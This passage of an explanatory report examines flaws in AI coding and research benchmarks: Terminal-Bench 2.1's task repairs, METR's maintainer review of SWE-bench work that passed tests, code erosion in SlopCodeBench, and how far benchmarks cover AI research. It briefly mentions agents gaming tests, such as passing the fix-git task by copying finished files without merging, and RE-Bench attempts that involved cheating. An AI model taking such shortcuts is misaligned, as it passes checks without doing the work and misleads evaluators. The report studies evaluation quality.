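Version 2.1 repairs 28 tasks, or 31% of the benchmark. The AI developer Z.ai had already identified 11 of these in its own corrected version, and public reports and proposed fixes had covered others. The audit added 14.

The instruction and verifier did not match in 16 of the 28 tasks (57%). Drift affected 12 (43%), and environment problems affected 8 (29%). The percentages add up to more than 100 because eight tasks had both a mismatch and one of the other defects.

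One mismatch was in `query-optimize`, a task about making a database query faster. The verifier required the database file to remain byte-for-byte identical, but the instruction did not mention this. An agent could write a correct, fast query and still fail because it had altered the file while testing. The repair added the rule to the instruction. The release announcement from Terminal-Bench (2026) describes a different fault in the same task. The instruction specified one SQL dialect, but the tests required another. The task may have had both faults.

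The announcement also reports nine tasks with drift, not twelve, and Harbor's dataset page reports 26 modified tasks in total. Buchanan and colleagues list the defects and repairs task by task, so their figures are the easiest to check.

Drift occurred even though the developers had stored each environment as a ready-built image, because agents and tests can still use the internet, and what they find there can change. The repairs removed dependencies on online content where possible and tied the rest to fixed versions.

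Most of the environment problems came from tight limits on time, memory or processors. Task writers had set these limits from their own use, and some reference solutions barely fit within them. The maintainers raised the limits to give the reference solution and verifier at least 1.5 times what they needed. Buchanan and colleagues chose one rule for all tasks because tuning each task separately would have required many more runs and more subjective decisions.

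The maintainers could fix a mismatch between the instruction and the tests by changing either or both. Z.ai had changed the instruction to match the tests. Buchanan and colleagues object that this can give away part of the solution, whereas loosening the tests leaves the task as hard as its author intended. In version 2.1, six of the 16 mismatched tasks had changes to the tests but not the instruction, six had changes to the instruction but not the tests, and four had changes to both.

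### How reliable the audit was

Buchanan and colleagues ran the audit with two different coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4, and compared the main labels that the two gave all 89 tasks. Raw agreement can be misleading here, because two auditors who both call most tasks sound will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

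Two cheaper models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed on whether to flag a task in 79 of 89 cases (88.8%). Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.77. This implies that chance alone would have produced about 51.4% agreement, and that the models achieved 37.4 of the remaining 48.6 percentage points.

Claude Code and Codex had a kappa of 0.80, which is high, especially since they had to agree on the type of defect as well as its presence. The cheaper models agreed much less about drift, with kappas between 0.21 and 0.41, so Buchanan and colleagues relied on the rerun of the reference solution to detect it. Kappa measures only consistency, so two models that both missed a defect would still agree perfectly about it.

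The researchers checked the flags against the final list of repairs and found a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4%. These figures are consistent with an audit that flagged 35 tasks, 20 of which were among the 28 repaired.

Neither figure measures how well the audit finds defects on its own, because the audit had contributed 14 of the 28 tasks on the list. If it flagged all of those again, it found only six of the 14 that other people had identified. As in the BenchGuard study, the list is also an imperfect standard because it may omit real defects.

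Buchanan and colleagues ran a fairer test on Harbor-Index, a collection of tasks from 29 benchmarks. They audited 34 randomly chosen tasks, and the Harbor-Index team reviewed all 34 by hand, including those the audit had not flagged. The team confirmed 12 of the 14 flags, or 86%. It also found defects that the audit had missed, including a wrong reference answer, a grader that gave inconsistent verdicts, and a question with two plausible answers. Fourteen flags are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that many of the audit's flags were useful outside Terminal-Bench too.

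### Gabor's earlier audit

Before version 2.1 existed, Gabor audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 with a much simpler method. He gave Claude Opus 4.5 each task's instruction, files, reference solution and tests, and asked it to rate from 1 to 5 how well the tests covered the task. It gave one task a 2 and fourteen tasks a 3. Gabor reviewed these fifteen by hand. He rejected two findings, felt unqualified to judge three, and accepted the other ten, which make up 11% of the benchmark.

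This is much lower than 31%, but Gabor asked a narrower question. Rating test coverage mainly finds tests that are too lenient. It isn't designed to find drift or tight memory limits, and Gabor's model did not run anything.

`fix-git` received the lowest rating. In this task, an agent has to recover lost changes to a website from a project's history and merge them. Copies of the finished files were in another folder that the agent could read, and the tests checked only the files' contents, so an agent could pass by copying the files without merging anything. Version 2.1 repaired the task, but the average pass rate fell only from 98.3% to 95.0%. Either few agents had used the shortcut, or most of those that had used it could also do the task properly.

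The repairs do not address another of Gabor's findings. In `regex-log`, the reference solution accepts some IP addresses with leading zeros, which the instruction rules out, and no test checks for them. So at least one of the 61 tasks that version 2.1 left unchanged has a defect.

The comparison also includes a faulty task that the model flagged for the wrong reason. Aggarwal and Hu warn that such cases can inflate an audit's recall. Gabor's model flagged `extract-moves-from-video` for testing success only at a 90% threshold, but Gabor rejected this criticism because the instruction states the threshold. Version 2.1 repaired the task for a different reason, drift.

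Gabor was a research fellow at Fulcrum, a company that makes software for such audits, so he had some interest in showing that the audits work. He published his notes on the low-rated tasks, including the false alarms.

### What the repairs did to the scores

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents, each a model combined with a harness, on both versions. They report the average pass rate for every repaired task before and after the repair. Grouping the tasks by defect gives the following averages.

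| Defect | Tasks | Average change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch of instruction and verifier, with or without another defect | 16 | +25 points |
| Environment problem only | 4 | +5 points |
| Drift only | 8 | −5 points |

If pass rates on the other 61 tasks stayed the same, these changes would raise the average score on the whole benchmark by about 4.2 percentage points. Five tasks account for 3.4 of those points. All five had mismatches, and their pass rates rose from 15% or less to more than 50%.

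Drift was the second most common defect, but repairing it did not raise scores. In five of the eight tasks with drift alone, the maintainers repaired only the reference solution, which agents never see. Outside changes had broken that solution, but agents could apparently still do the task in other ways. The number of defects in a benchmark is therefore a poor predictor of how much they affect its scores.

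These repairs also give a rough idea of how much pass rates vary by chance. On four of the five tasks, the pass rate fell by 0 to 7 points, although the repairs changed nothing that should affect an agent's performance. Many of the pass-rate changes on other repaired tasks are no larger. On the fifth task, `overfull-hbox`, the pass rate fell from 53% to 37%. A faulty build had left the old verifier without a correct answer to compare against, so it had accepted outputs that the repaired one rejects.

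Buchanan and colleagues attribute the five largest gains to repairs of the verifier, which had often rejected valid solutions. The strongest evidence comes from two tasks about programs that work in two languages at once, where the maintainers changed only the tests and pass rates rose from 5% to 80% and from 5% to 67%. The explanation fits `torch-tensor-parallelism` less well. Its pass rate rose from 15% to 67% after the maintainers changed the instruction and the memory limit but not the tests. Agents may have done better because the new instruction told them more.

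Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most on the new version, 12.1 points, and rose three places in the ranking. The two weakest agents, which had scored below 40%, did slightly worse. Of the 28 repaired tasks, 19 were rated hard. An agent that rarely solves hard tasks gains little when a verifier stops rejecting correct solutions to them, and it can still lose points where a repair makes a test stricter.

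### Why the ranking barely changed

The agents' rankings on the two versions had a Spearman correlation of 0.958. This statistic compares ranks and ignores the size of the gaps between scores, and a value of 1 means the order is identical. No agent moved more than three places.

Scores can be wrong while the ranking is right if the defects cost every agent about the same. If a verifier rejects all solutions to five of 89 tasks, no agent can score above 94.4%, but their order on the remaining tasks is unaffected. The results for Terminal-Bench come close to this pattern. The line that best fits the 19 pairs of scores is

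new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score.

Agents that scored 40% and 80% on the old version would be expected to score 43.7% and 85.3% on the new one. Both old scores were too low, but the gap between them grows only from 40 to 41.6 percentage points.

The correlation is weaker evidence of a sound ranking than it may seem. The two versions share 61 unchanged tasks, so more than two-thirds of the test is the same. The agents also differ widely in ability, so only a large error would put a weak agent above a strong one. A correlation of 0.958 would still allow 12 of the 19 agents to move two places each. Buchanan and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the tasks, which gave a 95% interval of 0.88 to 0.98.

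Comparisons between agents with similar scores are much less secure. On the public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1, Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% and Claude Code with Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1%, each with a margin of error of about two points. Repairing a single task can change an agent's score by up to 1.1 points, more than three times the gap between these two.

Someone choosing between a strong and a weak model would have made the same choice using either the original or the repaired tasks. But a claim that a model can do a certain share of such tasks, or has crossed a fixed threshold, depends on the absolute score, which was wrong by as much as 12 points for one agent.

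### Time limits and harnesses

Even after tasks are repaired, an agent may run out of time, which is another source of error. More than half of the failed attempts on version 2.1 ended this way. The share was 68% for agents in Claude Code but 18% for those in Google's Gemini CLI. These figures exclude attempts that failed for technical reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a crashed server.

Buchanan and colleagues extended the agents' time limits to as much as 32 times the original. They compared OpenAI's models in two harnesses, the company's own Codex and Terminus-2, a simple one that the benchmark's team built as a common baseline. Under the standard limits, GPT-5.4 mini scored about 30 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2. With the extended limits, the gap shrank to 5 points. The 20-point gap for the larger GPT-5.4 also mostly disappeared. The models could solve most of these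 tasks in either harness, but they worked more slowly in Terminus-2.

Extra time did not help every agent equally. Small open models, such as Qwen 3.5 9B, solved more tasks with longer limits but levelled off well below the stronger ones. Most of the agents tested rarely timed out at the longest limit, so their remaining failures probably reflect a lack of ability.

Memory limits have a similar effect. Anthropic ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings, from strict enforcement of each task's limits to none (*Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, 2026). The score was 6 percentage points higher without limits than under strict enforcement. Raising the limits to as much as three times the specified resources reduced crashes but did not reliably change the score, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the agent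 began to succeed with methods that need more memory. On a statistics task, for example, some models start by installing a large set of standard packages, which exhausts the memory under tight limits. Other models write the necessary mathematics themselves and succeed.

Anthropic concludes that tight resource limits reward efficient strategies, while generous limits reward agents that can make use of more resources, and that both are legitimate to test. The company rigorously tested only its own models, so the size of the effect on other models is uncertain.

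Whether a benchmark should count speed as part of the skill depends on what its score is meant to show. An employer or laboratory comparing agents for daily work has good reason to care how long they take. A common time limit also keeps a competition fair. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) argued that a leaderboard must evaluate every entry equally, and the maintainers had one developer resubmit its results with the correct time limits.

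But an agent's score under a time limit also depends on the speed of the company's servers. If a model generates text more slowly because many people are using it, the agent completes fewer steps before time runs out. Anthropic's staff noticed that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, although they did not measure this formally. The original limits on Terminal-Bench came from the task authors' own use of resources, so they do not represent a deadline that an engineer would face. A short time limit can also hide an ability that the model has, which matters for claims about its capabilities, particularly those that inform safety decisions.

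Longer time limits and repaired tasks can each raise a score, so an evaluator who changes both at once cannot tell which one mattered. Anthropic changed both when it tested Claude Mythos Preview with the fixes for version 2.1 and a limit of four hours per task. The model's score rose from 82% to 92.1%, and GPT-5.4's rose from 68.3% to 75.3%. Comparing the two models under the new conditions is still useful, but the increases do not measure the effect of the repairs alone.

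The benchmark's maintainers have since set more generous time limits. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives agents eight hours for each task, and leading models rarely run out of time. From version 3.0, Terminal-Bench also tells agents how long they have, so that they can plan their work. The *Veritas* audit later confirmed that version 4.0 has defects of its own.

Correcting a task makes old scores harder to compare with new ones. A reader who maintains benchmarks raised this objection in reply to Gabor, noting that complex tests are slow to rerun and that companies often withdraw older models. The maintainers address this with version numbers that show how much work an update requires. A change to the first number means that agents must attempt the affected tasks again, a change to the second means that only the grading must be repeated, and a change to the third leaves the scores valid. Version 3.0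 made regrading possible by saving the files that each agent produces and checking them in a separate environment. A repaired verifier can then grade the saved work of a model that is no longer available, but that model's score cannot be updated if the instruction or the time limit has changed.

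## Expert review of work that passed the tests

A verifier that checks every stated requirement may still apply a different standard from the one working developers use. To measure the difference, researchers can give work that passed the verifier to the people who would decide whether to accept it in practice, without telling them who wrote it. They then compare the reviewers' verdicts with the verifier's.

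In open-source software, the expert reviewers are maintainers, the developers who look after a project. A contributor submits a change as a pull request, and a maintainer either merges it into the project's code or asks for revisions. SWE-bench tasks come from pull requests that maintainers merged, so the same projects can supply the tasks, the reviewers and some human work for comparison.

### METR's first comparison

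METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small trial of this idea, using 18 tasks from two large projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The projects' developers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. Of those four, all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, two had other weaknesses in the code, and one did not implement the core function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each of the four ready, about a third of the time the original work took.

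One task asked for a function that cuts text without splitting emoji and other characters made of several parts. The agent's function passed the tests and did the same job as the developers' version. But it was longer, contained unnecessary checks, and did not use an existing library function that would have done part of the work.

Four attempts are too few to estimate a rate. If half of all passing work were ready to merge, a sample of four would still contain none about 6% of the time. The reviewers also knew that an agent had written the code, and they did not maintain either project.

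### The maintainer study

METR (2026) published a larger study in March that addressed both problems. METR recruited four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The research organisation Epoch AI had produced the changes in earlier runs of five models. The main evidence comes from the 265 changes that had passed the tests. METR used the other 31, which had failed, to look for false rejections.

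The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They worked on GitHub, in private copies of the projects, and METR asked them to review as they normally would. For each change, they decided whether to accept it, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how far it had progressed towards being ready to merge.

METR made allowances for the agents by removing leftover debugging files and telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, the fault that all four passing attempts had shared in 2025. The maintainers could not run the projects' automatic checks, so METR told them that the changes had passed a set of tests. Maintainers saw several attempts at the same task at different times, but METR found no sign that this made them stricter or more lenient.

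METR did not reveal who had written each change, although a maintainer might have remembered a human change or recognised a model's style. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) suggests why hiding the author matters. Within the same projects, maintainers merged openly agent-made contributions less often for nearly every type of change, but this was not true of contributions whose authors had not disclosed using an agent. The difference could arise because maintainers scrutinised the work of declared agents more closely, or because developers supervised those agents less.

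### Correcting for strict reviewers

The maintainers approved only about 68% of the human changes, so a rejection doesn't prove that a change was unfit to merge. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 0.68.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, passes the tests on 60, and the maintainers accept 24 of those 60 changes. METR counts the 40 failed attempts as rejections, so the approval rate is 24%, 36 percentage points below the test score. Dividing 24% by 0.68, the maintainers' approval rate for human changes, gives a corrected rate of 35%. The test score needs no correction because all the human changes passed the tests, so the corrected gap is 25 points.

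These numbers are close to METR's average results. The gap was 34.9 points before the correction and 24.2 points after it, with a standard error of 2.7. Together, the two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and that maintainers accepted their work on about 23%, or 33% after the correction. The corrected figures imply that maintainers would have refused about 42% of the passing work, which METR describes as "roughly half".

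The correction applies the earlier pass-rate formula to the maintainers, with a false-rejection rate of 32% and a false-acceptance rate of zero. It assumes that maintainers reject good work at the same rate whoever wrote it and never accept bad work. If they accepted some bad work, the real gap is larger. If they recognised some human changes and accepted them with little scrutiny, 68% is too high and the real gap is smaller.

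The 68% also comes from only 47 changes, and METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty from that small sample. The true approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, which would put the average gap between about 16 and 29 points. The evidence is therefore much stronger that a gap exists than that it has any exact size.

Some of the rejected work was nearly ready. The maintainers judged the human changes to be 90% complete on average, which suggests that they often disagreed with the original reviewers only about finishing touches. METR repeated the analysis, this time counting a change as a success if the maintainer considered it more than 80% complete. The uncorrected gap fell from 34.9 to 23.8 points, so about a third of it came from work that the maintainers considered almost finished.

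METR also assumed that maintainers would have rejected every change that failed the tests. The audits of SWE-bench Verified found that many of its tests are too strict, partly because, according to OpenAI, each was written to validate one specific change. The 31 failed changes in METR's study covered 27 tasks, and the tests had rejected valid work on only one of those tasks (3.7%). If 3.7% of all failed attempts were acceptable, the corrected gap would shrink by only about two points. But METR did not choose the 31 changes at random, and one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, which would cut the gap roughly in half.

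### Functional faults and objections to quality

Some of the rejected changes failed to resolve the reported problem, contained bugs, or broke other parts of the project. The tests wrongly accepted these changes, and better tests could in principle catch them. In other cases the maintainer objected mainly to the code's quality, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Tests could accurately check what such code does and still give no indication that a maintainer would refuse it.

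Maintainers' reasons for rejecting passing work differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had far more work accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also had more passing work rejected for functional faults. Claude Opus 4 had hardly any more accepted than 3.7 Sonnet. It improved mainly by passing the tests on tasks that 3.7 Sonnet had failed, with code that maintainers faulted only for quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks, compared with 63 for Sonnet 4.5, but METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

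Whether objections to quality should count depends on the claim being tested. An evaluator may reasonably ignore many of them when asking if a model can find and fix a bug, but not when estimating how much of a developer's work it could take over, because a person would have to do the remaining work.

### Time horizons and the trend

METR also converted both sets of verdicts into time horizons, the 50%-success measure it later applied to GPT-5.6 Sol. It fitted a curve for each model relating success to SWE-bench's estimates of how long each task would take a person.

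| Model | Changes that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers' verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The fall in Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon from about 50 minutes to 8 looks much more dramatic than a 24-point gap, partly because the horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If success declines only gradually as tasks get longer, a moderate drop in the success rate shortens the horizon a lot. SWE-bench tasks also cover a narrow range of lengths, and human completion times are estimated only in broad ranges, such as 15 minutes to an hour. METR does not describe correcting these horizons for the 68%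 baseline, so the maintainers' general strictness may account for part of the fall. METR considers the large difference between the two horizons robust but draws no firm conclusion about how fast they are growing.

The evidence on the trend in approval rates is weak too. The corrected approval rate rose more slowly than the test score, by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). In scikit-learn, the approval rate rose faster than the test score.

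The blog Entropic Thoughts went further, concluding from the same data that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. It found that a constant merge rate fitted the results better than a rising one, with squared errors of 0.0100 and 0.0129, or typical misses of about 10 and 11 percentage points. Such a small difference across only five models can't establish that progress stopped, and the blog acknowledges that nobody had measured newer models as carefully.

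### How far the result extends

The result applies to first attempts, because METR gave the agents no chance to revise their work after a review. The human changes had an advantage, since developers usually revise their work after feedback before a project merges it. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code, and it expects that better instructions could resolve many of the objections.

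Projects merge agents' pull requests more often than METR's maintainers accepted agents' work, but the higher rate doesn't refute METR's because it measures a different process. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that projects had merged 71% of 33,596 pull requests by agents, whereas METR's maintainers accepted about 40% of the work that had passed the tests, before any correction. In ordinary use, developers can choose which of an agent's changes to submit, and they can improve a change during review. Merge rates also depend on circumstances unrelated to the code. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) found that some fixes went unmerged because of workflow or timing.

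The small number of reviewers is a more serious limitation. Only scikit-learn had two maintainers, and they reviewed different changes, so METR could not measure how often two maintainers would agree about the same change. The corrected gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Since pytest had one reviewer, its large gap could reflect either the project or the person. The models' test scores on these three projects were close to their scores on the whole benchmark, so the tasks were probably not unusually easy or hard. Those scores don't show whether the maintainers were typical, and many smaller projects have lower standards.

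The models in METR's study are also old; the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in 2025. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence about newer ones. Maintainers of 36 projects wrote criteria in advance for what they would accept. Tests and language models then apply the criteria, so no maintainer has to read each new attempt. Some criteria are "blockers", which a change must meet to be merged, and a change that fails any of them scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

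Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the current version, reports scores of 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Leading models therefore still fall well short of these maintainers' standards, at least on tasks chosen to be hard. The scores are not merge rates, so they can't show whether the gap METR found has narrowed. Cognition also sells a coding agent and includes its own model in the ranking. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* is an outside description of the previous version, but its results come from Cognition's leaderboard.

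### When agents extend their own code

A maintainer who rejects working code because of its quality is often predicting that it will be hard to change later. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when agents have to build on their own code. Its 36 programming problems are divided into a total of 196 stages. At each stage, the agent receives new requirements and the code it wrote earlier, but no record of its previous conversation. In one problem, it first builds a tool that searches Python files, then has to add other programming languages and more complex kinds of search. An agent that designs the first version around Python alone has to rewrite much of it later.

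No human reviewers judge the code. Orlanski and colleagues instead measure verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicates or match known wasteful patterns, and structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. They calculate the second measure by giving each function a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code),

where complexity is a standard count of the separate paths through the function. Erosion is the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of the whole program. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, and four with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 16 × 10 = 160, and the small ones have 4 × 5 = 20 each. Erosion is 160/240, or 0.67.

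None of the 15 models solved every stage of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of the stages, although an early mistake could count against it repeatedly because each stage includes the earlier tests. Erosion rose during 77% of the runs, and verbosity during 75.5%. In one run, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's code grew from 38 lines to 240. The model had written nearly identical code for each of seven options, when one shared function would have been enough.

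Orlanski and colleagues compared this code with 473 Python projects on GitHub. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in the projects, while verbosity averaged 0.44 and 0.19, respectively. Erosion rose in 53% of the projects' histories. The comparison is rough because the agents wrote new programs while many of the projects were mature, and one stage of an agent's work can add far more code than a single commit to a project. The researchers also drew some of the wasteful patterns they counted from verbose code they had observed, so the measure may detect agents' verbosity better than people's.

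Telling agents to avoid wordy and overcomplicated code reduced erosion and verbosity but did not generally stop the decline in code quality. For GPT-5.5, erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, but the share of stages that passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. A developer who chose instructions by test score alone would have picked the ones that produced worse code by these two measures.

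It is less clear that the decline in quality hurt the agents. Erosion had almost no correlation with success at the next stage (−0.02) and a weak one with its cost (0.17), while the amount of code correlated much more strongly with cost (0.50). Erosion may not measure what makes code hard to extend, or agents may cope with untidy code better than people do. METR raised the second possibility in 2025, noting that AI systems have more memorised knowledge and better short-term memory than people, but it thought it somewhat unlikely that this would make code-quality standards unimportant.

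### What reviewers notice and what they miss

A FrontierCode task shows how a reviewer can object to code that behaves correctly. The agent had to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in a program, and the maintainer had made correct use of the function a blocker. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the screen's error output. The user sees the same message either way. But if a developer later changes the function to send warnings to a file, the first line of these warnings will go to the file while the rest still goes to the screen.

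Tests of the program's current output can't detect this problem. They also can't detect when an agent reimplements something the project already has, as with the text-cutting function from 2025. Maintainers notice such faults because they know the rest of the code and how people are likely to change it. Once they have described a fault, someone can add it to a rubric. The main advantage of expert review over checking stated requirements is therefore that it can uncover requirements nobody thought to write down.

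Reviewers are less reliable at judging what code does when they only read it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 agent-written fixes that were meant to make software faster and that maintainers had merged. Measurements confirmed the improvement in 18 cases, but nine of the fixes made no significant difference or made the software slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the original code, so they could not have revealed that a fix had failed to help.

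Other faults appear only after the work is merged. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged contributions by agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human contributions to the same projects. When they were merged, the contributions that later needed a fix looked almost the same as the rest.

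## How much of AI research the tasks cover

Even if a verifier checks every requirement of a task and a maintainer would accept the work, the task may represent only a small part of a researcher's job. Verifier reach concerns the requirements of a single task, whereas workflow coverage is the share of the job's activities that a benchmark's tasks require and score. A benchmark of debugging tasks could have flawless verifiers and still leave out everything a researcher does before and after debugging. A benchmark that asked for a complete study could require every activity in the job while its verifier checked only the format of the report.

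To measure coverage, an evaluator needs a description of the job that does not come from the benchmarks themselves.

### What AI researchers do

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports one-hour interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers, carried out for Epoch AI. Their descriptions of their work fell into six areas. Creating hypotheses includes choosing a research direction and planning particular experiments. Designing experiments covers most of the engineering, such as writing a first working version, making it more efficient and fixing bugs. Running experiments means allocating computing power and watching training runs for problems. Analyzing results means working out whether they support the hypothesis and what caused them. The other two areas are communication, which is mostly informal discussion within a project, and studying other people's work.

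Researchers move back and forth between these areas. Someone testing a new model design may get an unexpected result, form a hypothesis about its cause, and run a smaller experiment to check it before returning to the original question.

Importance and working time are also distributed very differently across research activities. Six of the eight researchers stressed that planning and hypotheses are extremely important, but their descriptions suggest that these take little dedicated time. All eight described engineering and debugging as time-consuming. Counting the areas a benchmark covers can therefore overstate or understate how much of AI research it represents. A debugging benchmark covers a small part of the list but perhaps a large part of researchers' working time, and it omits the decisions about plans and hypotheses that determine whether that time is well spent.

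Eight interviewees, recruited through their publications and professional contacts, cannot represent the whole field. The job also varies with the size of the experiments. Researchers who worked on small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate activity, while two who worked on large ones described it as a significant challenge, and one of the two kept a spreadsheet to organise training jobs. The interviews predate current agents, which may have changed how researchers divide their time.

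### Four benchmarks compared with the job

The table below compares four benchmarks across the six areas. The newest is AIRS-Bench, which Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues introduced in February 2026 as a test of the full research process.

| | RE-Bench | MLE-bench | PaperBench | AIRS-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied to the agent | Goal, measure of success, working solution to improve | Competition description, data, measure of success | Paper to replicate, without its code | Problem, dataset, measure of success, no code |
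| Creating hypotheses | Ideas for improving the solution | Choice of approach | Supplied by the paper | Choice of approach |
| Designing experiments | Required | Required | Code required, experiments described in the paper | Required |
| Running experiments | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Analyzing results | Needed to choose the next change | Needed to choose a submission | Needed to check the replication | Needed to choose a submission |
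| Communication | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Studying other work | Optional | Optional | One paper | Optional |
| Scored | Performance of the final solution | Predictions on hidden data, compared with medal thresholds | Rubric items on code, execution and results | Usually predictions on hidden data, compared with the best published result |

All four benchmarks require a good deal of experimental work, but the agent never has to decide which problem is worth studying. One of Owen's interviewees said he spent much of his time on that question at the start of a research cycle. Creating hypotheses in these benchmarks is therefore closer to what Owen calls detailed planning, in which a researcher works out how to pursue a direction that somebody has already chosen.

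A task can also require an activity without scoring it. Apart from PaperBench, the benchmarks score only the end result, so an agent that tries fifty changes and keeps the best one can score as well as one that understands why a change worked. In research, the second agent would have learned something it could use in the next experiment.

How much of AI research a benchmark appears to cover depends on who divides the research into parts. Lupidi and colleagues use four stages (hypothesis, implementation, experimentation and analysis) and credit both RE-Bench and MLE-bench with all four. Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ARE-bench*, use seven stages, including surveying the literature and writing, and conclude that neither benchmark covers the research workflow. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ASI-Bench*, credit RE-Bench with full coverage of choosing a method but MLE-bench with only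 partial coverage. Each of these papers introduces a new benchmark and gives it full marks for coverage.

Such comparisons also contain errors, or at least debatable choices. Lupidi and colleagues list PaperBench as giving the agent a baseline solution, although Starace and colleagues withhold the original code. Readers should check what each task supplies before relying on a comparison table.

### RE-Bench

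Wijk and colleagues had human experts attempt the same RE-Bench tasks as the agents, so the two can be compared directly. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts in seven research-engineering environments, or about ten attempts per environment. Because the environments measure different things, Wijk and colleagues normalised the scores, setting the supplied starting solution at 0 and a strong reference solution at 1.

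In 2024, agents did better than the experts on short time budgets and worse on long ones. Zhang and colleagues point out that the human result for 32 hours, the longest budget, is the best of four separate eight-hour attempts. Nobody worked on an environment for 32 hours, so the result benefits from selecting the best attempt but not from the chance to build on the first day's findings.

Those results are out of date. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* gives average success rates from METR's published run logs, counting each attempt as either a success or a failure. Two models from 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 1% and 8%. GPT-5 reached 38%, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 62%, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 97%, which leaves the benchmark almost no room to distinguish better models.

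The newer rates do not show how the models compare with the experts, because the lab does not state what score counts as a success. GPT-5.3-Codex, at 25%, did worse than the older GPT-5, so the rates may reflect more than research skill. One possible cause is that METR usually counts attempts that involve cheating as failures.

Even a perfect success rate would leave much of the job that Owen's interviewees described untested. An agent in RE-Bench starts with a working solution and a fixed goal, and can measure its progress with a numerical score. It does not need to persuade colleagues that the goal matters, or recover from choosing the wrong one. An eight-hour task also cannot show whether an agent would abandon a disappointing line of work after several weeks.

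### AIRS-Bench

AIRS-Bench gives the agent no starting code. Its 20 tasks come from 17 machine-learning papers and cover fields such as language, mathematics, molecules and forecasting. Each consists of a problem, a dataset and a measure of success. In one task, the agent predicts how closely related pairs of sentences are in meaning. The best published method achieved a correlation of 0.854 with the correct ratings. The agent has 24 hours and one graphics processor to write the code, train a model and submit its predictions.

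Lupidi and colleagues normalised the scores so that 0 is the score of the weakest valid solution and 1 is the best published human result. Agents exceeded the human result on four tasks and fell short on the other 16. The models tested included GPT-4o and o3-mini, which were already old by February 2026, so the four successes were a low estimate of what agents could do at the time.

A month later, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) reported in *AIRA2* that their agent exceeded the human result on six of the 20 tasks. AIRA2, a research agent from Meta, uses Google's Gemini models and normally runs experiments on eight graphics processors at once. The increase from four to six therefore combines the effects of newer models, a different harness and probably more computing power.

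Exceeding a published result is also easier on some datasets than on others. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) gave agents six tasks in designing AI methods and tested 12 configurations on each. Eight of the 12 results on GoEmotions, a dataset for recognising emotions in text, matched or exceeded the best human result, compared with two of the 60 results on the other five tasks. On one forecasting dataset, even the best agent's error was 34.7% higher than the best human method's. The number of tasks on which agents beat people therefore depends heavily on which tasks the benchmark includes.

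### How much depends on what the task supplies

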